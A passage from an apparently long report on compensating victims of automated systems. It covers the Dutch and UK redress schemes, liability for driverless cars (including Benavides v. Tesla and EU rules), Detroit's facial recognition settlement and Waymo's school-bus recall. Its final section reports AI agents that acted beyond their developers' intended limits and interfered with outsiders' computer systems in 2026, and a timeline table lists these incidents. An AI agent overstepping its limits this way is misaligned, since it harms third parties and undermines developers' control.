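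The department isn't fully independent either, because the government owns the Post Office. The inquiry recommended a standing public body that could design and run compensation schemes whenever a public authority has wronged people. Van Dam and colleagues similarly wanted the Dutch finance ministry to let an independent person propose each settlement, because the ministry was a party to the dispute.

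The Dutch case suggests that the body at fault can pay too much, although the usual worry is that it will pay too little. According to NRC's sources, politicians and senior officials ignored warnings about wrong payments because they feared that people would accuse the government of mistreating citizens again. At the same time, van Dam and colleagues found that a fear of overpaying could dominate decisions about larger losses. A ministry protecting both its reputation and its budget may be lenient when a refusal would make headlines and strict when the sums are large, whereas an outside body would have less reason to do either.

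Outside checks also have to look for both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. An independent panel has reviewed more than 34,000 of the Dutch ministry's proposed refusals, and in 2025 it disagreed with about 3%. But it doesn't review proposed approvals, so it was unlikely to notice that the ministry was paying people who didn't qualify. Checking a random sample of approvals each year would have cost little and might have exposed the problem before it involved thousands of parents.

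### Fujitsu's share and the restorative programme

Taxpayers have paid for almost all the Horizon redress so far. Fujitsu told MPs in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but it didn't name a sum. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately" and ministers to clear the remaining Shortfall Scheme claims by the end of the year, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Fujitsu had still not contributed in November, judging by the headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

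The government was right not to make sub-postmasters wait for Fujitsu to pay. A scheme can compensate people first and recover the money from a supplier later, so that a dispute between the organisations responsible doesn't delay payments to victims. But once the victims have their money, the supplier is under less pressure to pay. The government could have reduced this problem by agreeing with Fujitsu on a percentage before anyone knew the final bill.

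A restorative justice programme began in May 2026 in which sub-postmasters can meet representatives of the organisations that harmed them. It started six years after the Shortfall Scheme, and by then most claimants had already settled. Dutch parents wait for SGH even though a faster form is available, which suggests that many people want a conversation as well as money, and would have wanted it sooner. The meetings should remain separate from decisions about payment so that nobody has to relive the worst years of their life in front of the Post Office to be paid.

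## Legal liability: three ways to make someone pay for a crash

The Dutch and British governments set up their compensation schemes after scandals that harmed thousands of people. Someone hurt in a single accident has no such scheme to apply to and has to rely on ordinary liability law, which determines who must pay for an injury and what the injured person has to prove.

Suppose a driverless taxi turns a corner at dusk and hits a woman crossing from behind a parked van. The impact breaks her leg, and she misses three months of work. Her claim for treatment, lost pay and pain is worth $60,000. She remembers only the headlights, but the taxi's sensors recorded the whole event.

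Three legal routes could get her the money, though few countries offer all of them.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Insurer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must prove | Somebody failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | The taxi or its software was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The taxi was driving itself and caused the accident |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly the taxi company | Mostly the manufacturer | Mostly the company, but the insurer has to get it, not her |
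| Who pays first | She does, with any sick pay or health insurance she has | The same | The taxi's insurer |
| How long it takes | Months if the company accepts fault, years if it doesn't | Often years | Probably months, though the route is almost untested |

### Negligence: how careful is careful enough?

To win in negligence, the woman must show that somebody owed her a duty of care, that they broke it, and that this caused her a loss. Anyone who puts a car on the road owes pedestrians a duty, and her broken leg is a loss, so the argument will be about whether somebody was careless and whether that caused the crash.

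If a person had been driving, the court would ask what a reasonable driver would have done in the seconds before the crash. Because the taxi had no driver, the injured person can instead look for carelessness in how the people who built and ran it tested the software, why they released it, and what they did about earlier near misses.

Reasonable care doesn't mean removing every bug. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which it is careless to leave out a precaution when

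B < P × L.

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose making its taxis slow down beside parked vans would cost the company $800,000 a year in longer trips. If this would prevent 20 injuries like hers each year, the expected loss is 20 × $60,000 = $1.2 million, and the company was careless not to do it. If it would prevent only 10, the expected loss is $600,000, and leaving it out was reasonable. To make this argument, she needs the fleet's accident figures and the cost of slower trips, and the company holds both.

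A court could instead judge the driving as if a person had been at the wheel. Its judgment would then depend heavily on which human driver it used for comparison. In January 2026 a taxi run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But that estimate was for a human who started at the same speed as the taxi. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time, and federal investigators set out to examine whether the taxi had been cautious enough.

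Comparing the machine with a careful human favours the victim when the machine makes a mistake that no person would make, as when the Cruise taxi failed to detect a woman underneath it. The comparison favours the company when machines can do better than people, for instance by using laser sensors in the dark. If every rival's taxi would have detected a woman at dusk, it seems wrong to excuse the one that missed her on the grounds that a human would have missed her too.

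Comparing the taxi only with its rivals doesn't work for the first company on the market, which has none, and one competitor's improvement could immediately cause everyone else's software to be judged careless. A better rule would require the software to drive at least as well as a careful human, and hold it to a higher standard wherever the company left out a known, affordable improvement.

Britain allows automated vehicles on the road only if they are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). This standard makes sense for a whole fleet, but it can't settle an individual claim, because a vehicle from a fleet ten times safer than human drivers can still hit somebody whom any driver would have seen.

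A company that expects to lose may settle quickly, as Uber did within two weeks of the Tempe crash. If the taxi company fights, the woman's claim may be too small to pursue. Where each side pays its own costs, two expert reports at $25,000 each would use up most of her $60,000.

### Product liability: what makes a car defective?

Product liability is usually strict, so the woman doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove that there was a defect. In the case against Tesla described below, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) set out the two tests that Florida uses for a faulty design:

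- **Consumer expectations:** the product wasn't as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended use, or in another use that the manufacturer could have foreseen.
- **Risk and utility:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and without it the product isn't reasonably safe.

The first test depends on whether ordinary people expect a driverless taxi to cope with someone stepping out from behind a van. They probably do, but few have a clear idea of how much warning it needs. The second test would require an expert to describe a better design, such as one that drives more slowly beside parked vans. That is close to Hand's formula for negligence, so strict liability for a design is similar to liability for negligence.

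Florida also requires expert testimony to prove a design defect. The victim must show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

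Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Their experts described several defects in the design:

- Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot on roads that it wasn't designed for.
- The car judged whether drivers were paying attention from the force of their hands on the steering wheel, so someone could hold the wheel and look at the floor.
- The car detected the road's edge, a stop sign and a pedestrian, but neither braked nor warned McGee.

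Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He admitted he was responsible for driving safely, and Tesla said he had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. Judge Beth Bloom left the question to the jury because an injury can have more than one substantial cause. McGee had testified he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to prevent a collision.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The sums below come from Reuters (2025) and Insurance Journal (2026).

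| Part of the award | Amount | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | $42.6 million ($19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo) | Tesla |
| McGee's 67% of the compensation | About $86 million | Nobody, because McGee wasn't a defendant and had already settled |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | Tesla |

Tesla's total is about $243 million, more than four fifths of it punitive damages. The judgment doesn't include two thirds of the jury's estimate of the victims' losses, and the amount McGee paid in his settlement isn't public.

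Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the verdict as a warning to Tesla that its "blame the driver" strategy may not persuade juries. A civil jury can divide responsibility between a distracted driver and the company whose design made distraction easier. In the criminal case after the Tempe crash, by contrast, only the safety driver was convicted.

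### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without the best evidence, a "snapshot" of what the car's systems detected and did. A Tesla's computer normally compiles one after a serious crash and sends it to the company. The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced some video and logs but maintained that it had never received the snapshot.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so it had been on the company's servers for more than five years.

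The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the data, and asked Bloom either to decide the case against Tesla or to treat the defect as proved. She refused both in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent, but not that it had withheld the data wilfully, and ordered it to pay the costs the delay had caused. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. That seems to be a mix-up with a case over another fatal crash, since Electrek (2025) had attributed that finding to a different judge, Michael Robinson.

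A woman with a $60,000 claim could hardly have paid for this search. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurers keep a wreck until they know what happened, but as a pedestrian she didn't own the car and couldn't have had it preserved.

### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, while the appeal was pending, business groups and the states of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The states want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million, and Tesla's total would fall to roughly $170 million.

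In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the business groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the law judges a car by what was known at the time. They also warn that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake needlessly and cause a collision behind it.

The point about braking is serious, because the victims' proposed design could have hurt other people. The argument is weaker on where drivers could use Autopilot. One of Tesla's experts admitted that the company could have limited the system to suitable roads. General Motors already did so, though Tesla replied that GM's system was meant for hands-free driving and wasn't comparable. The National Transportation Safety Board had also recommended such a limit to Tesla after an earlier crash, so the company can't easily claim the idea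 was unknown.

Benavides's family first sued in 2021. By December 2026, more than seven and a half years had passed since the crash.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates payment from blame. If an insured vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it hurts, whether or not anyone was careless or anything was defective. For the woman with the broken leg, the process would look like this:

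1. She sends the insurer her medical reports and proof of lost pay.
2. The insurer checks that the taxi was driving itself, which is easy when nobody was at the wheel, and that it caused the accident.
3. The insurer pays her, with a deduction if she was partly to blame.
4. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever would have been liable to her, such as the software company.

The last step still involves negligence or product liability, but the insurer argues the case, and the woman already has her money. An insurer is also much better at arguing it, because it employs lawyers and engineers. It may also have seen 30 similar crashes, so it can spot a pattern that no single victim could.

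In England an insurer normally has three months to investigate an injury claim after acknowledging it, so claims should take months. If the vehicle's owner had failed to install a safety update, the insurer would still have to pay the pedestrian and could then recover the money from the owner.

The Act doesn't prevent every dispute. Suppose the taxi was moving slowly and the woman ran out so close to it that no vehicle could have stopped in time. It is unclear whether the taxi "caused" the accident. The Act covers accidents that a vehicle partly causes but doesn't explain how to decide whether a vehicle was a partial cause. If courts decide this by looking at how well the taxi drove, the parties will be arguing about fault again.

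Insurer-first payment could also weaken the incentive to make cars safer. If insurers find it too expensive to pursue manufacturers, everyone who owns such a vehicle will pay for defects through their premiums. This matters less for taxis, because the company that chooses the software usually pays the premium too.

The scheme has had little practical effect so far. The 2018 Act applied only to vehicles on a government list of those that could safely drive themselves, and the list was still empty when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The new Act replaces the list with an authorisation system. A company, such as the manufacturer, will be primarily responsible for each vehicle's driving offences, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

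| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2026 | Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect |
| 9 September 2026 | Consultation on the safety principles closed |
| 7 January 2027 | Restrictions on marketing vehicles as self-driving take effect |
| Second half of 2027 | Expected full implementation, including authorisation |

Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) gives the permit date, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives the marketing date. The government planned small pilots of taxis and buses without safety drivers from spring 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Accelerating automated vehicles*. A pedestrian hit by a pilot vehicle would have to rely on the older rules unless the government has recognised that vehicle as self-driving under the 2018 Act.

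### Germany: the keeper pays

Germany gets a similar result from a much older rule. The keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries that arise from its operation, except in cases of force majeure such as an extraordinary natural event. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The rule applies whether a person or a program was driving, so German law needed less rewriting than British law, which had relied on proving that a driver was negligent.

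German lawmakers made two useful changes for automated driving. They doubled the limit on the keeper's strict liability for death and injury to €10 million per accident, and they required keepers of highly automated cars to have the recorded driving data passed on to anyone who needs it for a claim. The data rule might have shortened the dispute in Florida, but it only helps if the company can find the data.

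### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985, but the old directive was written with physical goods in mind. The revised directive expressly covers software and AI systems, including those accessed through the cloud. A bill before the Bundestag would adopt these rules in Germany and treat software as a product in its own right. Free and open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

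The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If the taxi went into service earlier, the old rules will generally still apply.

Under the new ones, the woman would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court could help her in several ways. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) sets them out:

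- Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to, the court presumes that the taxi was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned, for example by driving onto the pavement.
- If she proves a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
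- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They matter most for errors like the one in the example, where the taxi may have braked half a second late. That isn't an obvious malfunction, and no pedestrian could explain it without the company's records.

Two of the directive's rules would have changed the Benavides case considerably. Bloom refused to treat the defect as proved because she didn't find that Tesla had acted in bad faith. The directive presumes a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence, whatever the reason, though a company could presumably avoid the presumption by finding the data before trial, as happened in Florida. The directive also doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party helped cause the harm, so Tesla would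 have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation and could have tried to recover McGee's share from him. European courts rarely award punitive damages, though, so Tesla's total bill would probably have been smaller.

Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Countries can choose to remove this defence, and Finland will continue to do without it. The defence could bring back the responsibility gap for learning systems, even though the law is supposed to ignore fault, because a company may argue that nobody could have discovered what the software would later learn. But courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective, which should make that argument harder to win.

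### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Unlike the old rules, it has no €500 threshold for property damage. It doesn't cover:

- financial loss without an injury or damage, such as a false debt
- distress that falls short of a medical condition
- damage to the defective product itself
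- property that the owner uses only for work
- data that somebody uses for professional purposes
- discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own

The directive covers the woman's broken leg and lost pay, but most of the other people in the cases so far would get nothing from it. The students and jobseekers with false debts lost money, and the car rental firms whose bookings an agent deleted lost professional data.

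### Which countries are ready

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were going to miss it. The table combines Wolf Theiss's review of central and eastern Europe, which runs to late November, with Reed Smith's review of the whole EU from late summer.

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Bill in parliament | Czech Republic (November); Germany, Netherlands (late summer) |
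| Draft published but not adopted by late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Romania |
| Draft prepared by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by late summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany and the Netherlands expected to finish in the autumn, so the first row may be too short. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

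Delay can hurt victims because a private person generally can't enforce a directive against a company until the country has passed its own law. If the taxi hit the woman in a country that was late, she would have to rely on the old rules, and perhaps sue the government for her loss. Bulgaria's draft tries to avoid this by applying retroactively to products sold after the deadline.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

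In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The directive would have left the definition of carelessness mostly to national law.

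This would have helped some people the product rules don't cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased system. She has no injury or damaged property, so she has to rely on national law, and the company holds the evidence.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, officially because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the member states and the European Parliament. Industry groups had argued that the revised product rules and the AI Act made another law unnecessary, and the Commission was trying to show that it could cut regulation. Axel Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in the Parliament, objected. The industry argument holds for someone with a broken leg but not for the job applicant, because the product rules don't cover her loss and the AI Act gives her no claim for compensation.

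### Does strict liability punish the safer car?

The case for strict liability is that the company knows far more about the software than the victim does and can spread the cost across millions of trips. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to fix any problem when the fix costs less than the resulting injuries, including problems no court would have found.

The main objection is that it could discourage a technology that saves lives. If robotaxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers do, but their owners have to pay for every injury they still cause, fares will rise and some passengers will drive themselves instead. The business groups supporting Tesla make a similar argument about what they call an "innovation tax".

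Some arithmetic shows when this worry is justified. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians over a certain distance, and pay compensation for a share f of them, because in the other cases the driver wasn't at fault. Robotaxis covering the same distance injure 100 × r pedestrians and, under strict liability, pay for all of them. If the average payment is the same, the robotaxis pay less in total whenever

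r < f.

The best evidence on r comes from Waymo. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, so r is about 0.08. The count included crashes that were not Waymo's fault. If human drivers injure 100 pedestrians and pay half of them, 50 people are compensated. Robotaxis driving the same distance would injure about eight, so at most about eight would be compensated. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

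These figures need some caution because Waymo staff took part in both studies. The distance is also too short to conclude much about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would have caused fewer than one on average over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's record doesn't carry over to other companies, as the Cruise crash showed, and still less to systems like Autopilot that need a human to keep watching. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported little evidence that such systems prevent crashes.

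Even so, for a fleet as safe as Waymo's appears to be, strict liability alone would be a small burden. It could become large if juries awarded much more against companies than against ordinary drivers. In the example, the average payment would have to be more than six times as high before the robotaxis paid more in total. Punitive damages could do that, since Tesla's came to almost five times its share of the compensation. But punitive damages are for serious misconduct and don't follow from strict liability. Capping them would be a better way to address this risk than making a woman with a broken leg prove that an engineer was careless.

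The objection is stronger for a newcomer whose taxis are only a little safer than human drivers. If r is 0.7, the company pays for 70 injuries while human drivers pay for 50, even though it has prevented 30. Under a fault-based rule, the company would pay less while it improved, but the people it injured would bear part of the cost of that improvement. Germany avoids this choice because the keepers of human-driven cars are strictly liable too, so a robotaxi company pays less than they do as soon as its cars injure fewer people.

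## Preventing a repeat: what a promise of change requires

Liability gives a company a financial reason to fix its software, but it can instead keep paying for injuries and change nothing. A guarantee of non-repetition is a change in a system, rule or institution meant to prevent the same harm from happening again.

Some victims want a promise of change more than money. In 2020 police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software matched his photo to a thief's. At first he wanted only an apology and new rules for the software, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). An apology is easy to give, but an organisation that changes how it works gives something up, so the victim has better reason to think it took the harm seriously. The change also protects other people. Williams told Metro Times that "what happened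 to me could have happened to anyone".

Organisations often say that they have learned lessons. A promise of change is worth more than that if it meets four conditions:

1. It names a specific change, so that people can tell whether the organisation has made it.
2. Somebody outside the organisation can check.
3. Somebody is entitled to enforce it.
4. Breaking it costs the organisation more than keeping it.

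The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm was specific, and an inspector general checked it, but when officials abandoned much of the plan, harmed civilians couldn't enforce it.

### The Williams settlement

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture with a database of photos and returns the closest matches. The local news site BridgeDetroit reports that in Williams's case, police then showed six photos to a shop employee and asked which man was in the surveillance video. The employee, who hadn't been there during the theft, picked Williams.

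The lineup added very little evidence, though it seemed to confirm the match. The software searches a database for faces that resemble the culprit's. If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, every match is wrong, but the best ones may still look a lot like him. When police put one of these lookalikes in a lineup, a witness is likely to choose him because of the same resemblance, so both results show only that two faces are similar.

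In 2019, Detroit barred arrests based solely on a facial recognition match, but its rule still allowed an arrest based on a match and a lineup. In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the software produced her photo and the victim picked it out. She sued, but in August 2025 a judge dismissed the lawsuit, ruling that her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. Her lawyer planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

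Williams's own lawsuit ended in June 2024 with a settlement. The city admitted no liability but paid him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The other main terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

| Condition | What the city agreed to |
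|---|---|
| Named change | Police need independent evidence against a person before putting them in a photo lineup, and can't make an arrest based only on a match and a lineup |
| Way to check | Police report every week to the city's Board of Police Commissioners, and audit all arrests and warrants from February 2017 to August 2023 that followed a match |
| Enforcement | Either side can ask the federal court to enforce the agreement until June 2028, and police can't propose weaker rules before then |
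| Consequence | The court can order the city to comply and may award legal costs; officers who break the facial recognition rules face dismissal |

The city has now promised not to arrest anyone based only on a match and a lineup. This goes further than the law did in Woodruff's case, where the judge rejected her claim even though police had relied heavily on both.

Detroit police have since almost stopped using the software. They ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure is 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits the new rules for the drop. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, so the safeguards have hardly been tested against false matches. Williams's prediction that a repeat would be far less likely in Detroit looks right, but mainly because police now search so rarely.

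The checks are weaker than the rules. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that breached policy that year, but the department is reporting on itself. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but it couldn't immediately supply a summary. It also said it had no data on how often the software had led to an arrest, even though the audit was supposed to identify those arrests up to August 2023. The audit clause requires police to tell prosecutors about any arrest or warrant that lacked independent evidence, but it doesn't require them to tell the person arrested.

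LaDonna Crutchfield's disputed arrest shows why that matters. In January 2024, before the settlement, six officers arrested her at home in front of her children over a shooting, then released her hours later. She says facial recognition identified her. Police say they never used it and that a partial number plate led them to her. Her lawyer obtained a heavily redacted report that mentioned a "database search", according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit alleges incorrect facial recognition led to woman's arrest in Detroit* (2025). Under the new rules, police must attach the record of a facial recognition search to any warrant request and give it to prosecutors if charges follow. The department says it arrested Crutchfield without a warrant, and she was released without charge, so even now someone in her position might never find out whether police had used facial recognition.

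The settlement also protects nobody outside Detroit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, says wrongful arrests have continued across the country since it sued on his behalf in 2021. By 2026 it knew of at least 14 people police had wrongly arrested because of false facial recognition matches. The total doesn't show how many of the arrests took place in 2025 or 2026, and cases can take a long time to surface. Crutchfield, for example, sued 13 months after her arrest. At least 15 states now restrict or regulate the technology, but Michigan's state police still run searches for local forces that haven't signed an agreement like Detroit's.

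### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and drivers generally have to wait until the sign retracts. Waymo's driverless taxis had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company produced a software release that predicted other road users' movements in a new way. With this release, a taxi waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

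| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known case of the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a correction in all 3,067 taxis |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new investigation into whether the correction was adequate |

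The details up to December come mainly from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). No taxi had hit anyone while passing a bus. But in Austin, Texas, one taxi passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road, according to a letter from the school district, Austin ISD.

Human drivers can't all be corrected at once. Austin fitted cameras to its 519 school buses in 2024 and began fining drivers who passed the buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, which a district official attributed to fewer repeat offenders. Each of those drivers had to learn separately, whereas Waymo changed every taxi in under two weeks. But the fault had also reached the whole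 fleet through a single software release, while one driver's bad habit endangers only the children on that driver's route.

The correction didn't end the violations. The school district had counted 19 by 20 November, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. That letter was too reassuring, because Waymo only began installing the correction that day, and some of the taxis in those five cases may not have had it yet. The later violations are harder to attribute to incomplete installation. In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed. The total reached 24 by mid-January. In November 2026, NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*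 (2026) reported. NHTSA hasn't yet determined why.

One incident suggests a reason. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. The worker's mistake had no obvious connection to the fault in the recall, so Waymo may have fixed what it said it would fix while its taxis kept passing buses for other reasons. A promise about software should therefore name the result, such as "our cars will stay stopped for school buses", as well as the change in the code.

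The recall has a mixed record on the other three conditions. The district could check Waymo's promise without Waymo's help because it had its own cameras. Its bus drivers hadn't reported any problem, and it found the violations only when the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its footage, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A city without cameras would have had to trust the company. NHTSA has a national count but marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a taxi can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket.

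NHTSA can enforce the promise by pressing for another recall, but the school district can't. The fines are also trivial. By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets, and Waymo had paid each one on time (Texas Tribune, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts the fine at $300 per ticket, which makes the total $7,500.

A promise to fix software also has to hold through later updates. Waymo's fault came with a release that changed how its taxis made predictions, and any later release could bring it back. Engineers guard against this with regression tests, which rerun past failures on each new version before its release. A company whose system has harmed someone should have to add the failure to its tests permanently and show the regulator the results.

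### Taking a system out of use

Withdrawing a system is the surest way to stop it from repeating an error, but companies and governments rarely do it. Williams welcomed Detroit's new safeguards on facial recognition but would have preferred that the police "not use it at all", he said in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The ACLU wants the technology banned.

The usual objection to a ban is that people will do the work instead, and may do it worse. Michigan's state police argue that without the software, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which would slow investigations and put the public at greater risk. This is mostly an argument about speed. The argument about errors is stronger, because people made serious mistakes in Williams's case too. Nobody should have asked an employee who hadn't seen the thief to identify him. A ban on the software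 would not have stopped that practice. Under the settlement, only someone who saw the suspect in person can now view a lineup, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect's.

The objection is harder to assess for Waymo. In November 2025 the school district demanded that the company stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. In December it said that its updated taxis handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, and some of Waymo's passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars if the taxis had been off the road.

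But comparing 24 violations with 7,000 doesn't show which is safer, because Austin has far more human drivers than driverless taxis. The useful figure is the share of stopped buses that each kind of driver passes. Suppose people pass 2% of the stopped buses they meet. If Waymo's taxis met 600 and passed 24, their rate was 4%, twice the human rate. If they met 4,800, it was 0.5%, a quarter of the human rate. Waymo can work out how many its taxis met, but the public can't. A company that says people would do worse should have to publish the numbers behind that claim.

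A system that is safer overall can still be worse in one situation, and its operator can withdraw it from that situation alone. Waymo did this twice in 2026. It restricted motorway driving while it worked on a fault that could send taxis into closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment of that recall. It also tightened the weather limits on where taxis could operate because of a fault that could let them drive into floodwater, according to NHTSA. In both cases Waymo had no permanent fix yet, whereas with the buses it believed it had one. That belief was a fair reason to keep driving in November 2025, but a poor one by mid-January, when the violations were still happening. The pause the district wanted would have been expensive, since it covered more than eight hours a day and both rush hours. Keeping the taxis off streets with school bus stops at pick-up and drop-off times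 would have cost much less, and Waymo could have lifted the restriction once the district's cameras showed that its taxis were waiting for the buses.

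## When a company's AI agents harm outsiders: the incidents of 2026

Austin's school district could catch Waymo's taxis because its buses had cameras. Most of the organisations that AI agents harmed in 2026 had no such check. The companies responsible were training or testing new models, and the people they harmed hadn't agreed to take part and mostly didn't know anything had happened.

In each case, the agents acted outside the limits their developers intended and interfered with computer systems that belonged to outsiders.

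| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the victim learned the source | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two organisations it reached | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | Unclear | Late summer |
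| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | Unclear | Unclear | Mid-September, from outside researchers |
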